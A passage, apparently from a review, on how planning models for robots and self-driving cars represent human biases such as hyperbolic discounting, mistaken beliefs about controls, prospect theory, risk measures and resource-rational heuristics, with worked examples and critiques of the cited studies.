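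On rounds held back from training, the action this model rated most probable matched the player's 65% of the time in the crossing game and 72% on the highway, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method with an unlimited horizon. A mixture of policies can fit more behaviour than a single policy, whatever the policies represent, so the better fit alone doesn't prove that people's foresight varies in this way. However, measures based on the inferred horizons correlated with players' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which is some evidence that they reflect the players as well as the model's flexibility.

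### Misjudging chances

The illusion-of-control formula raises the chance of each outcome to the power n, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a step on the frozen lake goes where the walker intends with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. With n = 2, the chances become 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015. The walker then passes closer to the holes than is wise. At the junction, where pulling out carried a 1 in 100 chance of a crash worth −1,000 points, the same exponent shrinks that chance to about 1 in 10,000. The driver pulls out because doing so now seems to lose only about 0.1 points on average, while waiting loses 4.

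Chan and colleagues name this formula after the illusion of control, the finding that people overestimate their power over random events, but it matches that finding poorly. A gambler with this illusion might believe that choosing the numbers personally makes a lottery ticket more likely to win. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, an exponent of 2 turns it into about 1 in a million, so the simulated gambler would consider the ticket *less* likely to win. No exponent changes the odds of a fair coin. The formula captures overconfidence that the most likely outcome will happen, which is a reasonable account of somebody walking on ice but has little to do with lotteries.

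The optimism formula shifts a person's believed probabilities towards outcomes they would like. With ω = 0.001, the driver at the junction believes the chance of a crash is 0.0037 instead of 0.01. Going is then worth −3.7 and waiting −4, so the driver slightly prefers to go. A pessimist with ω = −0.001 believes the chance is 0.027, which makes going worth −27. On the frozen lake, Chan and colleagues' optimist takes a risky step past a hole towards the larger reward, where a rational walker would always move away.

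Because ω multiplies the value of the outcome, the distortion grows with the stakes. The optimistic driver who underestimates the chance of a serious crash by almost two thirds would underestimate the chance of a scratch worth −10 by only 1%. So the formula implies that people misjudge the chances of disasters most. That might be true of some people, but it is much more specific than the finding that many people overestimate their chances of good events and underestimate their chances of bad ones.

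### Caring only about the peak

Suppose a person must choose between two three-hour evenings, one with hourly rewards of 6, 6 and 6 and the other with 1, 1 and 10. The first evening has the higher total, 18 against 12. At α = 1, the formula for the most intense moment gives the evenings values of 6 and 10, so the person chooses the second evening. At α = 0, only the first hour counts, so the person chooses the first evening.

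This formula is based on the peak-end rule, under which people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its ending, and pay little attention to how long it lasted. The formula leaves out the ending. It also applies to choices about the future, whereas the rule describes how people look back. Someone may remember an evening by its peak without having planned the evening around it.

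Pain causes a bigger problem because the formula always takes the larger number. At α = 1, an hour worth −10 followed by an hour worth 0 has a total value of 0. A simulated patient would be indifferent between a painful hour at the dentist and an hour in the waiting room, although the worst moment is the one the patient would probably remember.

### Changing one's mind as a reward gets close

Under hyperbolic discounting, a person values a reward r that arrives after a delay d at r ÷ (1 + k × d). With k = 0.2 per day, 110 dollars in 31 days are worth 15.3 and 100 dollars in 30 days are worth 14.3, so the person prefers to wait the extra day. Offered 100 dollars today or 110 tomorrow, the same person compares 100 with 91.7 and takes the 100 dollars. If the choice stays open, the person switches when the smaller sum is five days away. This discount rate is steep, but any k above 0.1 would reverse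 the preference between these two sums.

Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal, because each extra day of delay multiplies the value by γ no matter when that day falls. Someone with γ = 0.95 always waits for the 110 dollars, and someone with γ = 0.85 never does. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a proof that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals.

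Modelling Human Cognitive Biases in Planning-Based Models of Behaviour gives a gym example of hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + kt. Here k = 1 and each action takes one step. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. From home, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats doing nothing. Once the person is at the gym, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better.

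The person's behaviour depends on how they plan around this conflict. A *naive* planner doesn't anticipate the change of mind, buys the membership and then goes home without exercising. A *sophisticated* planner foresees that the membership would go to waste and never buys it. A third type, which Skalse and Abate call *resolute*, sticks to the original plan and exercises. All three behave identically under exponential discounting, so a modeller who adopts hyperbolic discounting also has to choose between them.

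### Why one value per state is not enough

The ordinary Bellman update gives the gym state a single value, computed from the best action there. A person planning at home therefore expects to take that action, whether it is exercising or going home, and does take it on arrival. Changing the formula for combining r with V(s′) doesn't alter this agreement between plan and action, as long as each state keeps one value and the person acts on it.

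This applies to the hyperbolic update in Chan and colleagues' scheme. For one reward R that arrives after n steps, a little algebra gives:

1 ÷ V = 1 ÷ R + k × n

The update makes people impatient, but it never changes which of two rewards they prefer when both are postponed equally. Each day of postponement adds the same k to both sides of the comparison. A person with k = 0.2 prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, and also prefers 100 dollars in a month to 110 dollars a day after that.

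It also makes them discount large sums more steeply than small ones, since the equation can be rearranged as V = R ÷ (1 + k × R × n). Many experiments have found the opposite. Alexander and Brown's original 2010 version of this update included a scaling factor to prevent the problem, as Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) explain in *Discounting of reward sequences*, but Chan and colleagues leave it out. The factor divides V(s′) by the size of the expected reward, which restores the usual hyperbola for a single payment.

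*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) shows that replacing γ with 1 ÷ (1 + k) at every step also fails to produce hyperbolic discounting. A ten-second wait should multiply the value by 1 ÷ (1 + 10k), and it does if the model treats the wait as one long step. But if the model splits the wait into ten one-second steps, it multiplies the value by 1 ÷ (1 + k) ten times, which is exponential discounting again.

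The proposed solution is to keep many exponential discounters, each with its own γ and its own set of values, and to average them only when choosing an action. If the γs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is a hyperbola. When all the discounters shared one set of values, discounting over a chain of steps was exponential again.

The more direct solution is to let values depend on the delay from which the person views them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write the value of taking action a in state s, as seen from a delay d, in this way:

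Q(s, a, d) = r(s, a) ÷ (1 + k × d) + the expected value of Q(s′, a′, d + 1)

The delay d is 0 when the person really acts. A naive planner imagines choosing the next action, a′, with the delay d + 1, whereas a sophisticated planner uses the delay 0 because that will be the delay when the time comes to act. In the gym example, exercising is worth 2 from one step away but −1 when it is time to do it. Only the naive planner expects to exercise, so only the naive planner buys the membership.

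A short horizon belongs with these models because the value of a state after h updates depends on how many steps remain. Skalse and Abate treat it as a discount function that equals 1 up to a cut-off and 0 after it. A walker who always looks five steps ahead can therefore set off towards one reward, then turn towards a better one when it comes within five steps.

### How well hyperbolic discounting fits people

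Preference reversals, found in experiments with humans and animals, are the main reason for preferring a hyperbola to an exponential, but other formulas can produce them too. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, Van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) keep exponential discounting and transform the rewards instead. They prove that their model can match a hyperbolic discounter in every choice between a given reward now and a single larger reward later. The two models make different predictions about gambles and about rewards that arrive in a series. For instance, if the reward available now is 100, the transformed version predicts a preference for an even chance of 50 or 150 over a sure 100, while the plain hyperbola predicts indifference.

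Zarr and colleagues tested how 25 people, nearly all students, value a series of rewards. Each person repeatedly chose between an immediate sum and a later option, which was either a single payment of $1,000 or $3,000 or three payments of $1,000 spaced one or five years apart. The researchers adjusted the immediate sum over 14 choices until the person valued it about as much as the later option. Alexander and Brown's update predicts that payments close together increase each other's value. A model that discounts each payment separately and adds up the results fitted people's choices better. Kurth-Nelson and Redish's collection of discounters would also value the payments this way.

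The same data give only weak support for hyperbolic discounting. Exponential discounting was the best model for seven people, more than any other single model, while the other 18 were divided among five versions of hyperbolic discounting. On average, the exponential model and the basic hyperbola with separate payments fitted about equally well. The money was hypothetical and the answers were noisy, so a few dozen choices about real money might distinguish between the models better.

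*Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews studies that link steep discounting of money to several unhealthy behaviours. This link makes a person's discount rate worth measuring, but someone with a steep exponential discount rate would show the same pattern.

Evidence for sophisticated planning comes from people who remove their own future options. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) call this precommitment, a way of overcoming impulsiveness that other animals also use. A naive planner would see no reason to do it. In the experiment in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, people precommitted often, and it helped them obtain more of the larger rewards that required effort or waiting. However, the study also considers a motive that doesn't depend on foreseeing one's own weakness. Once the easy option is gone, choosing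 the hard one no longer means giving anything up, so the person may find it easier to start.

### Inferring tastes from someone who gives in to temptation

A model that allows only for random error will infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit values smoking. Evans and colleagues tried to avoid such conclusions when using their planners to infer preferences from behaviour. Their example is a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Each meal gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting up close and still be the worse meal overall.

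Alice, a naive planner, takes the shortest route to the café. It leads past a donut store, and she goes in. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she could have gone to the store's other branch, which was closer. Beth has similar tastes but is a sophisticated planner, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the temptation.

The model infers what such a person wants by assigning probabilities to many combinations of tastes, beliefs about which places are open, a discount rate k, a rationality parameter β and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). Bayes' rule then raises the probability of the combinations that make the observed route likely. For Alice's route, the likely explanations are that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the donut store, because she set out for it, but not by enough to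 resist the donut.

False beliefs add other explanations for a person's choices. Suppose Beth's longer route passes the noodle shop, which is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and found the door locked. If the model gives her a strong prior belief that the shop was open, her route also becomes evidence that she likes noodles, but if she knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way.

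One case combines three trips by the same person, who ends up at the donut store twice and takes the long route to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

They compared these inferences with human judgement in three experiments:

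- After seeing two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route. Giving in to temptation got the highest rating for Alice, and avoiding it got the highest for Beth.
- Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without seeing any earlier trips. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three most probable explanations were also the three most common ones.
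- When 50 people saw the three trips, 54% concluded that the person preferred the café.

The last result is less impressive than its closeness to 0.59 suggests. Its margin of error was 7 percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split, and the share of people who choose an answer is a different quantity from one model's confidence in it. Alice and Beth are also invented, so they have no real preferences to check the answers against. The experiments show that the model's inferences somewhat resemble an onlooker's, and onlookers can be wrong about a stranger's reasons. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority for later work.

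### Planning with the wrong picture of the controls

The formulas for optimism and control distort the true probabilities in a way the modeller chooses in advance. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead try to infer the person's own beliefs about what actions do. A driver who skids on ice may have steered correctly for a dry road. In the update, this driver plans with one P while the road follows another.

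The method starts with tasks whose goals are known, so the reward function is known too. For a candidate P, the softened Bellman update from inverse reinforcement learning gives the value of each action to someone who believes P, and the Boltzmann formula turns those values into action probabilities. The algorithm searches for the P that makes the person's recorded actions most likely. It adjusts P and the action values together, with a penalty wherever the values violate the Bellman equation for that P.

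Observing one task is rarely enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person always heads for the same target, a belief that every button leads straight there would explain anything they pressed. With several targets, a single P has to explain the person's behaviour in all of them, which rules out most such absurd beliefs. The researchers also tried assuming that some available action could really produce each outcome the person imagines.

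Once a machine has a model of how a user thinks the world works, it can correct their actions without knowing their final goal. When the user presses a button, the software infers where they expect to end up next, then takes the action that will actually bring them closest to it. Reddy and colleagues first tested this on simulated users who mixed up the buttons for moving around a grid, or who steered a moving object as if there were no inertia. The method identified both errors and guided the users to their targets.

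In another simulation, the researchers used the actions of a user who misunderstood the controls to infer what the user wanted. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the user understood the controls, learned the wrong rewards. It learned accurate rewards when the researchers first inferred the user's mistaken beliefs about the controls from tasks with known goals, then supplied it with those beliefs. Inferring the beliefs and the rewards together worked much less well.

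The test with real people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, in varying order. The researchers compared 100 random settings of the game's physics to find which beliefs about the game would best explain the unassisted play. Game speed mattered most, and the best match was a game slower than the real one. Players flew as if gravity were weaker than it was, and often hit the ground.

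With assistance, they landed successfully far more often and crashed less often. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also took 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady.

These results show that the correction was useful, but they are weaker evidence that players held a false belief. Assistance made the craft about 30% slower on average, which could help anyone, and the study did not compare it with simply slowing the game down. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted late might also fly as if the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know how a system works and still plan with a simpler version of it, because the full one is too demanding.

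The method also assumes that the person's picture stays the same. Reddy and colleagues consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system and still finds it unintuitive. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that Evans and colleagues make a similar assumption by keeping the person's policy fixed. In many situations people learn too quickly for such assumptions to hold. Someone driving a hired car may brake too hard at the first junction but normally by the fifth, when a correction based on the first would make the braking worse.

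## Risk and prospect theory in robots and cars

The optimism formula distorts probabilities in a way that is easy to compute, but it does not come from experiments on how people take risks. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman based cumulative prospect theory on such experiments. They published it in 1992 to describe how people choose between gambles, and it distorts both probabilities and rewards.

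*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) applies prospect theory to a self-driving car and a robot arm. It begins with a choice between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble pays $104 on average, but people tend to take the sure money. A robot that uses the Boltzmann model can't predict this, because for any β of zero or more, the model gives the option with the lower average payoff at most half the probability.

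### From a gamble to a choice

The theory starts from a reference point, often what the person already has, and treats each outcome as a gain or a loss from there. A gain or loss of x has this value:

v(x) = x^g for gains

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^m for losses

When the exponents g and m are below 1, each extra point matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) still uses them as the standard values. With these numbers, gaining 20 is worth 14.0 and losing 20 is worth −31.4.

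The next step turns probabilities into weights:

w(p) = p^c ÷ (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1 ÷ c)

The 1992 estimates of c are 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. They make unlikely outcomes count for more than they should, and likely ones for less:

| True probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight for a gain | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Weight for a loss | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

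Weighting every outcome separately would lead to absurd choices. For example, a gamble with a 10% chance of 105 points and a 10% chance of 104 is slightly worse than one with a 20% chance of 105. But a 10% chance has a weight of 0.19, so two of them would count for much more than one 20% chance, and the worse gamble would have a value of 22.3, against 15.7 for the better one.

Cumulative weights prevent this. The weight of a gain is w(chance of doing at least that well) minus w(chance of doing better). In the second gamble, 105 gets w(0.1) = 0.19 and 104 gets w(0.2) − w(0.1) = 0.07. The gamble is then worth 15.6, just below the first gamble. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst loss.

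The action's subjective value, U(a), is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its weight. Kwon and colleagues use U in the Boltzmann formula in place of the expected reward. If g, m, λ and c all equal 1, this is the ordinary Boltzmann model. Otherwise, the option with the lower expected reward can have the higher U, and the model can predict that most people will choose it.

### Stopping at a yellow light

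Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine returning a rental car as a traffic light ahead turns yellow. Running a red light carried a $500 fine, and stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The light would turn red either 5% or 95% of the time. Some questions stated the probability, some described what had happened to 380 earlier cars, and some gave no figure. People had either eight seconds to answer or as long as they liked.

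Most people stopped in every condition. Stopping was the better choice when the light turned red 95% of the time, but speeding up was better on average when it turned red only 5% of the time. When one option was much better than the other, people picked it 93% of the time, so they were not simply answering carelessly.

With a 5% chance of a $500 fine, speeding up costs $25 on average, so it is the better choice when the late fee is higher. Under the 1992 estimates, the 5% chance has a weight of 0.11, and a driver would accept a late fee of up to about $41 to avoid the risk of the fine. Loss aversion does not affect the choice if both outcomes count as losses, because λ multiplies both. Kwon and colleagues fitted the parameters to the answers instead of using the 1992 values. In the fitted model, drivers overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it.

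The researchers scored each model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares of people stopping and going are from the actual shares. They report its logarithm, so a more negative score is better. The risk-aware model averaged −5.7 and the Boltzmann model −3.3. The risk-aware model's advantage came from the questions with a 5% chance of a red light, since the models did about equally well at 95%.

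In the paper's motivating example, a self-driving car predicts that an oncoming driver will stop and turns left across the driver's path, just as the driver speeds up to beat the light. People in the survey made the opposite, less dangerous mistake of stopping too often, which would delay a waiting robot. Kwon and colleagues used only simulated choices to test drivers who sped up when they should have stopped. The risk-aware model fitted those choices better too, so it can represent aggressive drivers, but the simulation doesn't show how common they are.

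### Twenty points or a one-in-five chance of 105

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower took more effort but never fell, and it earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time and then earned nothing. Its expected reward was 0.2 × 105 = 21 points, slightly more than the stable tower's 20.

Kwon and colleagues asked 50 people online to choose between the two towers after watching five videos of each. The stable tower stood in all five of its videos, and the unstable one fell in four of its five. Most people chose the stable tower. The Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work gives a figure of 84% for the preliminary studies. The risk-aware model scored −8.7 and the Boltzmann model −1.3. If 84% of people chose the stable tower, a model that always predicted an even split would score about −1.4,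 roughly the same as the Boltzmann model.

Prospect theory does not automatically predict this preference. With the 1992 estimates, the two towers have these values:

Stable: 20^0.88 = 14.0

Unstable: w(0.2) × 105^0.88 = 0.261 × 60.1 = 15.7

The theory predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, which most people rejected. Without probability weighting, the value function would favour the stable tower, because the unstable one would be worth only 0.2 × 60.1 = 12.0. But the weighting raises the 20% chance to 26%, which is enough to give the unstable tower the higher value. With the same weighting, the stable tower has the higher value only if 20^g > 0.261 × 105^g, which requires the exponent g to be below about 0.81.

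Moving the reference point would also change the prediction. Someone might think of the 20 points as already theirs, because they are guaranteed. The unstable tower then offers a 20% chance of gaining 85 and an 80% chance of losing 20. Its value under the 1992 estimates is 0.261 × 49.9 − 0.669 × 31.4, or about −8, while the stable tower is worth 0. Either change accounts for the majority's choice, so a robot's designers can't assume the 1992 estimates will work. They need to choose parameters and a reference point that suit the task.

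Ten people from Stanford then built towers with a real robot arm. Each had ten practice rounds, half with each model, and then one recorded round with each. The participants built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot with the Boltzmann model predicted the unstable tower, so it often got in the way. One participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab".

People finished sooner with the risk-aware robot (t = 2.89), and its arm travelled a shorter distance (t = 2.24). The researchers treat the shorter distance as a sign of safety because the arm travels further when it has to replan around a person. They report both differences as significant at the 5% level, but a two-sided test with ten people requires a t of 2.26, so the difference in distance narrowly misses significance. Participants also rated the risk-aware robot as more efficient (t = 3.01). Their preference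 for working with it was only marginally significant (t = 2.09), although the Stanford AI Lab says in its summary simply that they preferred it.

Any model that predicted the stable tower would probably have brought the same benefits. A robot that only counted each person's choices during practice would usually have reached for the right cup too. The laboratory study is therefore evidence that better predictions help, but not that a robot needs prospect theory to make them.

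### Fitting choices and predicting them

In both surveys, Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. This favours the model with more parameters. The Boltzmann model has only β to adjust, while the risk-aware model has β, g, m, λ and two values of c. In the tower survey, Kwon and colleagues fitted all these parameters to a single number, the share of people who chose the stable tower.

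Many combinations of g and β can produce the same prediction. With the 1992 weighting, g = 0.7 with β = 1.2 and g = 0.5 with β = 0.92 both predict that 84% of people will choose the stable tower. If the prize for the unstable tower rises from 105 to 150 points, the first pair predicts 34% and the second 76%. A near-perfect score in the survey is therefore weak evidence of what people would do with a different prize.

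Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with too little data could overfit the risk-aware model, but they point out that both models learned from the same amount of data in every study. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but a model with six parameters needs more data than a model with one.

Their significance tests for the surveys are also weaker than they look. The researchers drew 30 sets of parameters for each model by random sampling. The degrees of freedom in the tower survey's test match those 30 samples rather than the 50 people, so the test appears to compare sets of parameters. Drawing more sets would make the result look more significant without any new survey answers.

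The robot also needs information about the rewards and probabilities that the person faces. Kwon and colleagues suggest that it could often learn them from experience, for instance by counting how many towers fall. That would be harder at a real traffic light, where the robot lacks information about how bad being late would be for the driver.

An appendix describes a better test, in which 17 people played two maze games. Each maze had two versions with different rewards. Players could see both versions but knew only that they had a 95% chance of being in one and a 5% chance of being in the other. The researchers fitted the models to each person's moves in one game and scored them on the other. The risk-aware model explained the new moves better, a difference significant at the 5% level. The study is small, but it tested the extra parameters on data that had not been used to fit them.

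In the mazes, twelve people gave up a sure 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth 1.25 on average. Fifteen chose a nearly certain 0.9 points over an option that usually gave 1.6 but had a 5% chance of losing 10, which is worth slightly more than 1 on average. At least ten people must have made both choices, gambling on a small chance of a large gain and avoiding a small chance of a large loss. The 1992 estimates predict both choices without any fitting, because they overweight small probabilities of both gains and losses.

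### Plans with several steps

Even in the mazes, Kwon and colleagues' model distorts only the next choice and computes the values of later states with the ordinary Bellman update. The simulated person therefore misjudges risk now but expects to judge it correctly from the next step on.

Distorting the probability at every step creates a new problem, because a plan's value then depends on whether it is judged as a whole or in stages. Suppose the unstable tower has to survive two stages, with chances of 0.5 and 0.4, so its overall chance of standing is still 0.2. Someone who judges the whole plan at once gives that chance a weight of 0.26, while someone who judges each stage separately gives the two chances weights of 0.42 and 0.37, which multiply to 0.16. Judged in stages, the unstable tower is worth only 9.3, and the 1992 estimates favour the stable one. Ordinary expected values are the same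 either way, which is why the Bellman update can work backwards one step at a time.

Brihaye and colleagues evaluate each plan as a whole. In their example, a person finds a betting coupon and can choose a safe bet or a risky one. The safe bet has a 95% chance of paying €20. The risky bet costs €5 to enter and has a 51% chance of leaving the person €50 up, a 5% chance of breaking even and a 44% chance of losing the €5. The risky bet gains more on average (€23.30 against €19), but the safe bet has a higher value under the 1992 estimates (11.07 against 10.19).

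If the person finds two coupons, the value is 21.79 for taking the safe bet twice, 21.99 for taking one of each, and 21.18 for taking the risky bet twice. A person who considers each bet separately will choose the safe one both times, although taking one of each has a higher value under the same theory. To predict the person's choices, a modeller has to know how far ahead they look when evaluating the bets.

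Sometimes the best plan requires a random choice, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy without randomness. In another of Brihaye and colleagues' examples, a person in one state can take a sure reward of 2 or a gamble that pays 5 one time in ten and 1 otherwise. The best plan is to gamble about 30% of the time, which keeps most of the sure reward and adds a small chance of 5 that the theory overweights.

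Brihaye and colleagues prove that their method can approximate the best plan as closely as desired. Its running time grows moderately with the number of states but exponentially with the number of distinct outcomes. That may be manageable for bets with four possible payouts, but a car journey has many more possible outcomes because it can lose almost any number of minutes.

Some evidence suggests that people distort probabilities when they plan routes. Yu's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Study of Human Behavioral Models for Engineering Applications*, tested whether random error, discounting and probability weighting could explain the paths people took through a spatial planning task. Models with discounting and especially probability weighting best explained most participants' paths. In a simulated rescue mission, a system that used these more realistic assumptions completed the task at about 13%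 lower cost.

Kryven, Yu and colleagues (2024) later compared several models of planning on a maze search task in *Approximate planning in spatial search*. They note that researchers still have no agreed model of how people plan in realistic settings such as navigation and search.

### Simpler measures of risk

Many engineers use a *risk measure* instead, which turns a range of possible costs into a single number. The simplest is the average, which describes a person who is neutral about risk. Entropic risk adds one parameter, θ:

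entropic risk = (1 ÷ θ) × log(average of exp(θ × cost))

θ is positive for a cautious person and negative for one who seeks risk. At the junction, pulling out carries a 1 in 100 chance of a crash with a penalty of 1,000, or 10 on average, while waiting has a penalty of 4. With θ = 0.005, the driver treats pulling out as a penalty of 181 and waits. With θ = −0.005, the driver treats it as a penalty of only 2 and goes. Entropic risk also suits planning over several steps, because judging a plan stage by stage gives the same result as judging it all at once.

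Chandra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers*, estimate θ from a driver's behaviour. They watch a car for five seconds, score how much it speeds, overtakes and zigzags, and convert the score into θ with a linear formula. A planner then works out how the cars will respond to each other. To find the formula, they simulated drivers with θ between −5 and 5 and scored how aggressively each drove. They therefore assume that aggressive drivers like risk, although some may just be in a hurry.

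Of the 27 people who watched two of the resulting simulations, 26 correctly identified the aggressive driver, which confirms that θ produces recognisable styles of driving. The benefit to the robot car was small. When the planner assumed that every driver was risk-neutral, its error in predicting how close the cars would come was at most 10%, or about 4 centimetres. The person whose driving supplied the score used a separate simulator and never reacted to the planner's car.

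In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) object to entropic risk because slight caution about moderate costs implies extreme caution about large ones. As with the optimism formula, the distortion grows with the stakes. With θ = 0.005, a 1 in 100 chance of a scratch that costs 10 seems about 3% worse than its average cost, while the same chance of a crash seems 18 times as bad as its average cost.

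Building on an earlier paper by Majumdar and colleagues, they propose *coherent* risk measures, which satisfy four rules:

- If one plan never costs more than another, its risk is no higher.
- Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by that amount.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Combining two risks is never worse than bearing them separately.

One example is the average cost in the worst 5% of cases. A crash happens in 1% of cases, so it makes up a fifth of the worst 5%. Pulling out therefore has a risk of 200, and the scratch has a risk of 2. Each risk is 20 times the corresponding average cost, so the exaggeration no longer grows with the stakes.

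Using any coherent risk measure is equivalent to considering a set of possible probabilities and planning for the worst of them. In the example, the driver acts as if the chance of a crash could be as high as 20%. The set can represent a person's uncertainty about the true probabilities as well as their dislike of risk. Singh and colleagues use the person's behaviour to infer both the set and what the person wants.

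The researchers tested the method with ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of doing nothing, speeding up or slowing down, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another.

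For one very cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind the leading car, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars about 22% better than a risk-neutral model. The risk-sensitive model inferred that the driver put the chance of the leading car slowing down at 50% to 85%, when it was really 30%. It did worse at a few moments when the cars were far apart, partly because it predicted braking too early. Singh and colleagues attribute this to slight overfitting and suggest that more data would help.

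*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2017) also infers rewards from risk-sensitive people. Its method can use models from behavioural economics. Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrated it on a model of how ride-sharing passengers respond to price changes, built from a company's prices and travel times. Singh and colleagues criticise the method because the modeller has to choose the risk measure in advance.

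The choice of risk measure limits which people a robot can model. Singh and colleagues' models range from neutral to extremely cautious, which leaves out drivers who seek risk. Entropic risk can model these drivers, but a single θ makes a person either cautious everywhere or bold everywhere. It therefore cannot reproduce the choices of at least ten maze players who gambled on a large gain and also avoided a large loss. Prospect theory can reproduce these choices, but it has more parameters and makes planning harder. None of these approaches describes a driver who simply keeps risk below some threshold.

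### When the other side responds

Drivers respond to each other, so Chandra and colleagues' planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which nobody can do better by changing only their own plan. If drivers behave as prospect theory describes, an equilibrium may not exist. The usual existence proof relies on people being willing to choose at random between two equally good actions, but someone who distorts probabilities may strictly prefer either action to a random choice between them.

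Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, simulated such conflicts in seven simple two-player games. Some agents maximised expected reward, while others represented people and used prospect theory with the 1992 estimates. The reference point changed during play, based on either the agent's own recent payoffs, its opponent's payoffs or the payoffs it expected.

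The two kinds of agent often behaved almost identically, and neither had a clear overall advantage. In one coordination game, a prospect-theory agent still chose an action about 10% of the time after learning that it was worse. Both actions were far above the agent's reference point, where the value function is flatter, so the agent gave them similar values. In a game designed to have no equilibrium under prospect theory, every pair of agents settled on fixed actions instead of mixing them as standard theory predicts. But two agents that maximised expected reward did the same, so prospect theory may not have been the cause.

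The study included no people, and Waldner and colleagues say they did not intend it to predict human behaviour. Its most useful feature for a robot car is the moving reference point. A driver who compares a late arrival with arriving on time sees it as a loss, while one who already expects to be late may see the same arrival time as a gain. Prospect theory with fixed parameters can predict different choices for these two drivers, and the car can't observe which comparison each is making.

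## Limits of memory, attention and computation

Prospect theory describes how people distort gains, losses and probabilities, but does not explain why. A modeller who uses it adds the distortion to the planner and estimates its size from people's choices. A modeller who uses resource rationality starts with a limit on a person's time, memory or attention, and derives the bias by working out how that person would decide if they made the best use of what they have.

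Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, express this as a choice between heuristics, or simple ways of reaching a decision:

best heuristic = the one with the highest [ expected value of the resulting decision − expected cost of the time and mental effort ]

Suppose a driver at the junction has looked both ways and can look again, with a penalty of 2 points for the time it takes. The penalty for a crash is 1,000 points. On a busy road, a second look lowers the chance of a crash from 0.004 to 0.001, which saves 3 points on average, so it is worth taking. On a quiet road, it lowers the chance from 0.001 to 0.0003, which saves only 0.7 points. A driver who uses time well therefore skips the second look on quiet roads and misses a larger share of the vehicles there than on busy roads. This error results from the time penalty for looking, not from a bias the modeller built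 in.

Lieder and Griffiths think people have usually already acquired a good heuristic through evolution, childhood development and experience, and just apply it without doing this arithmetic.

Several known biases fit this account. Someone who wants to win at least $5 may accept the second of seven gambles without reading the other five, because reading takes effort. People also tend to think mainly about the best and worst possible outcomes. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, but it can make them afraid of flying or keen on lotteries. It would also partly explain why people overweight small probabilities, as prospect theory describes.

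Ho and Griffiths think that modelling cognitive limits helps engineers most in new situations. A list of known biases gives little guidance about a task nobody has studied, but a modeller who knows the limit on people's memory, attention or computation can work out the best strategy for that task under that limit and predict that people will use something like it.

### Whether a cost can explain anything

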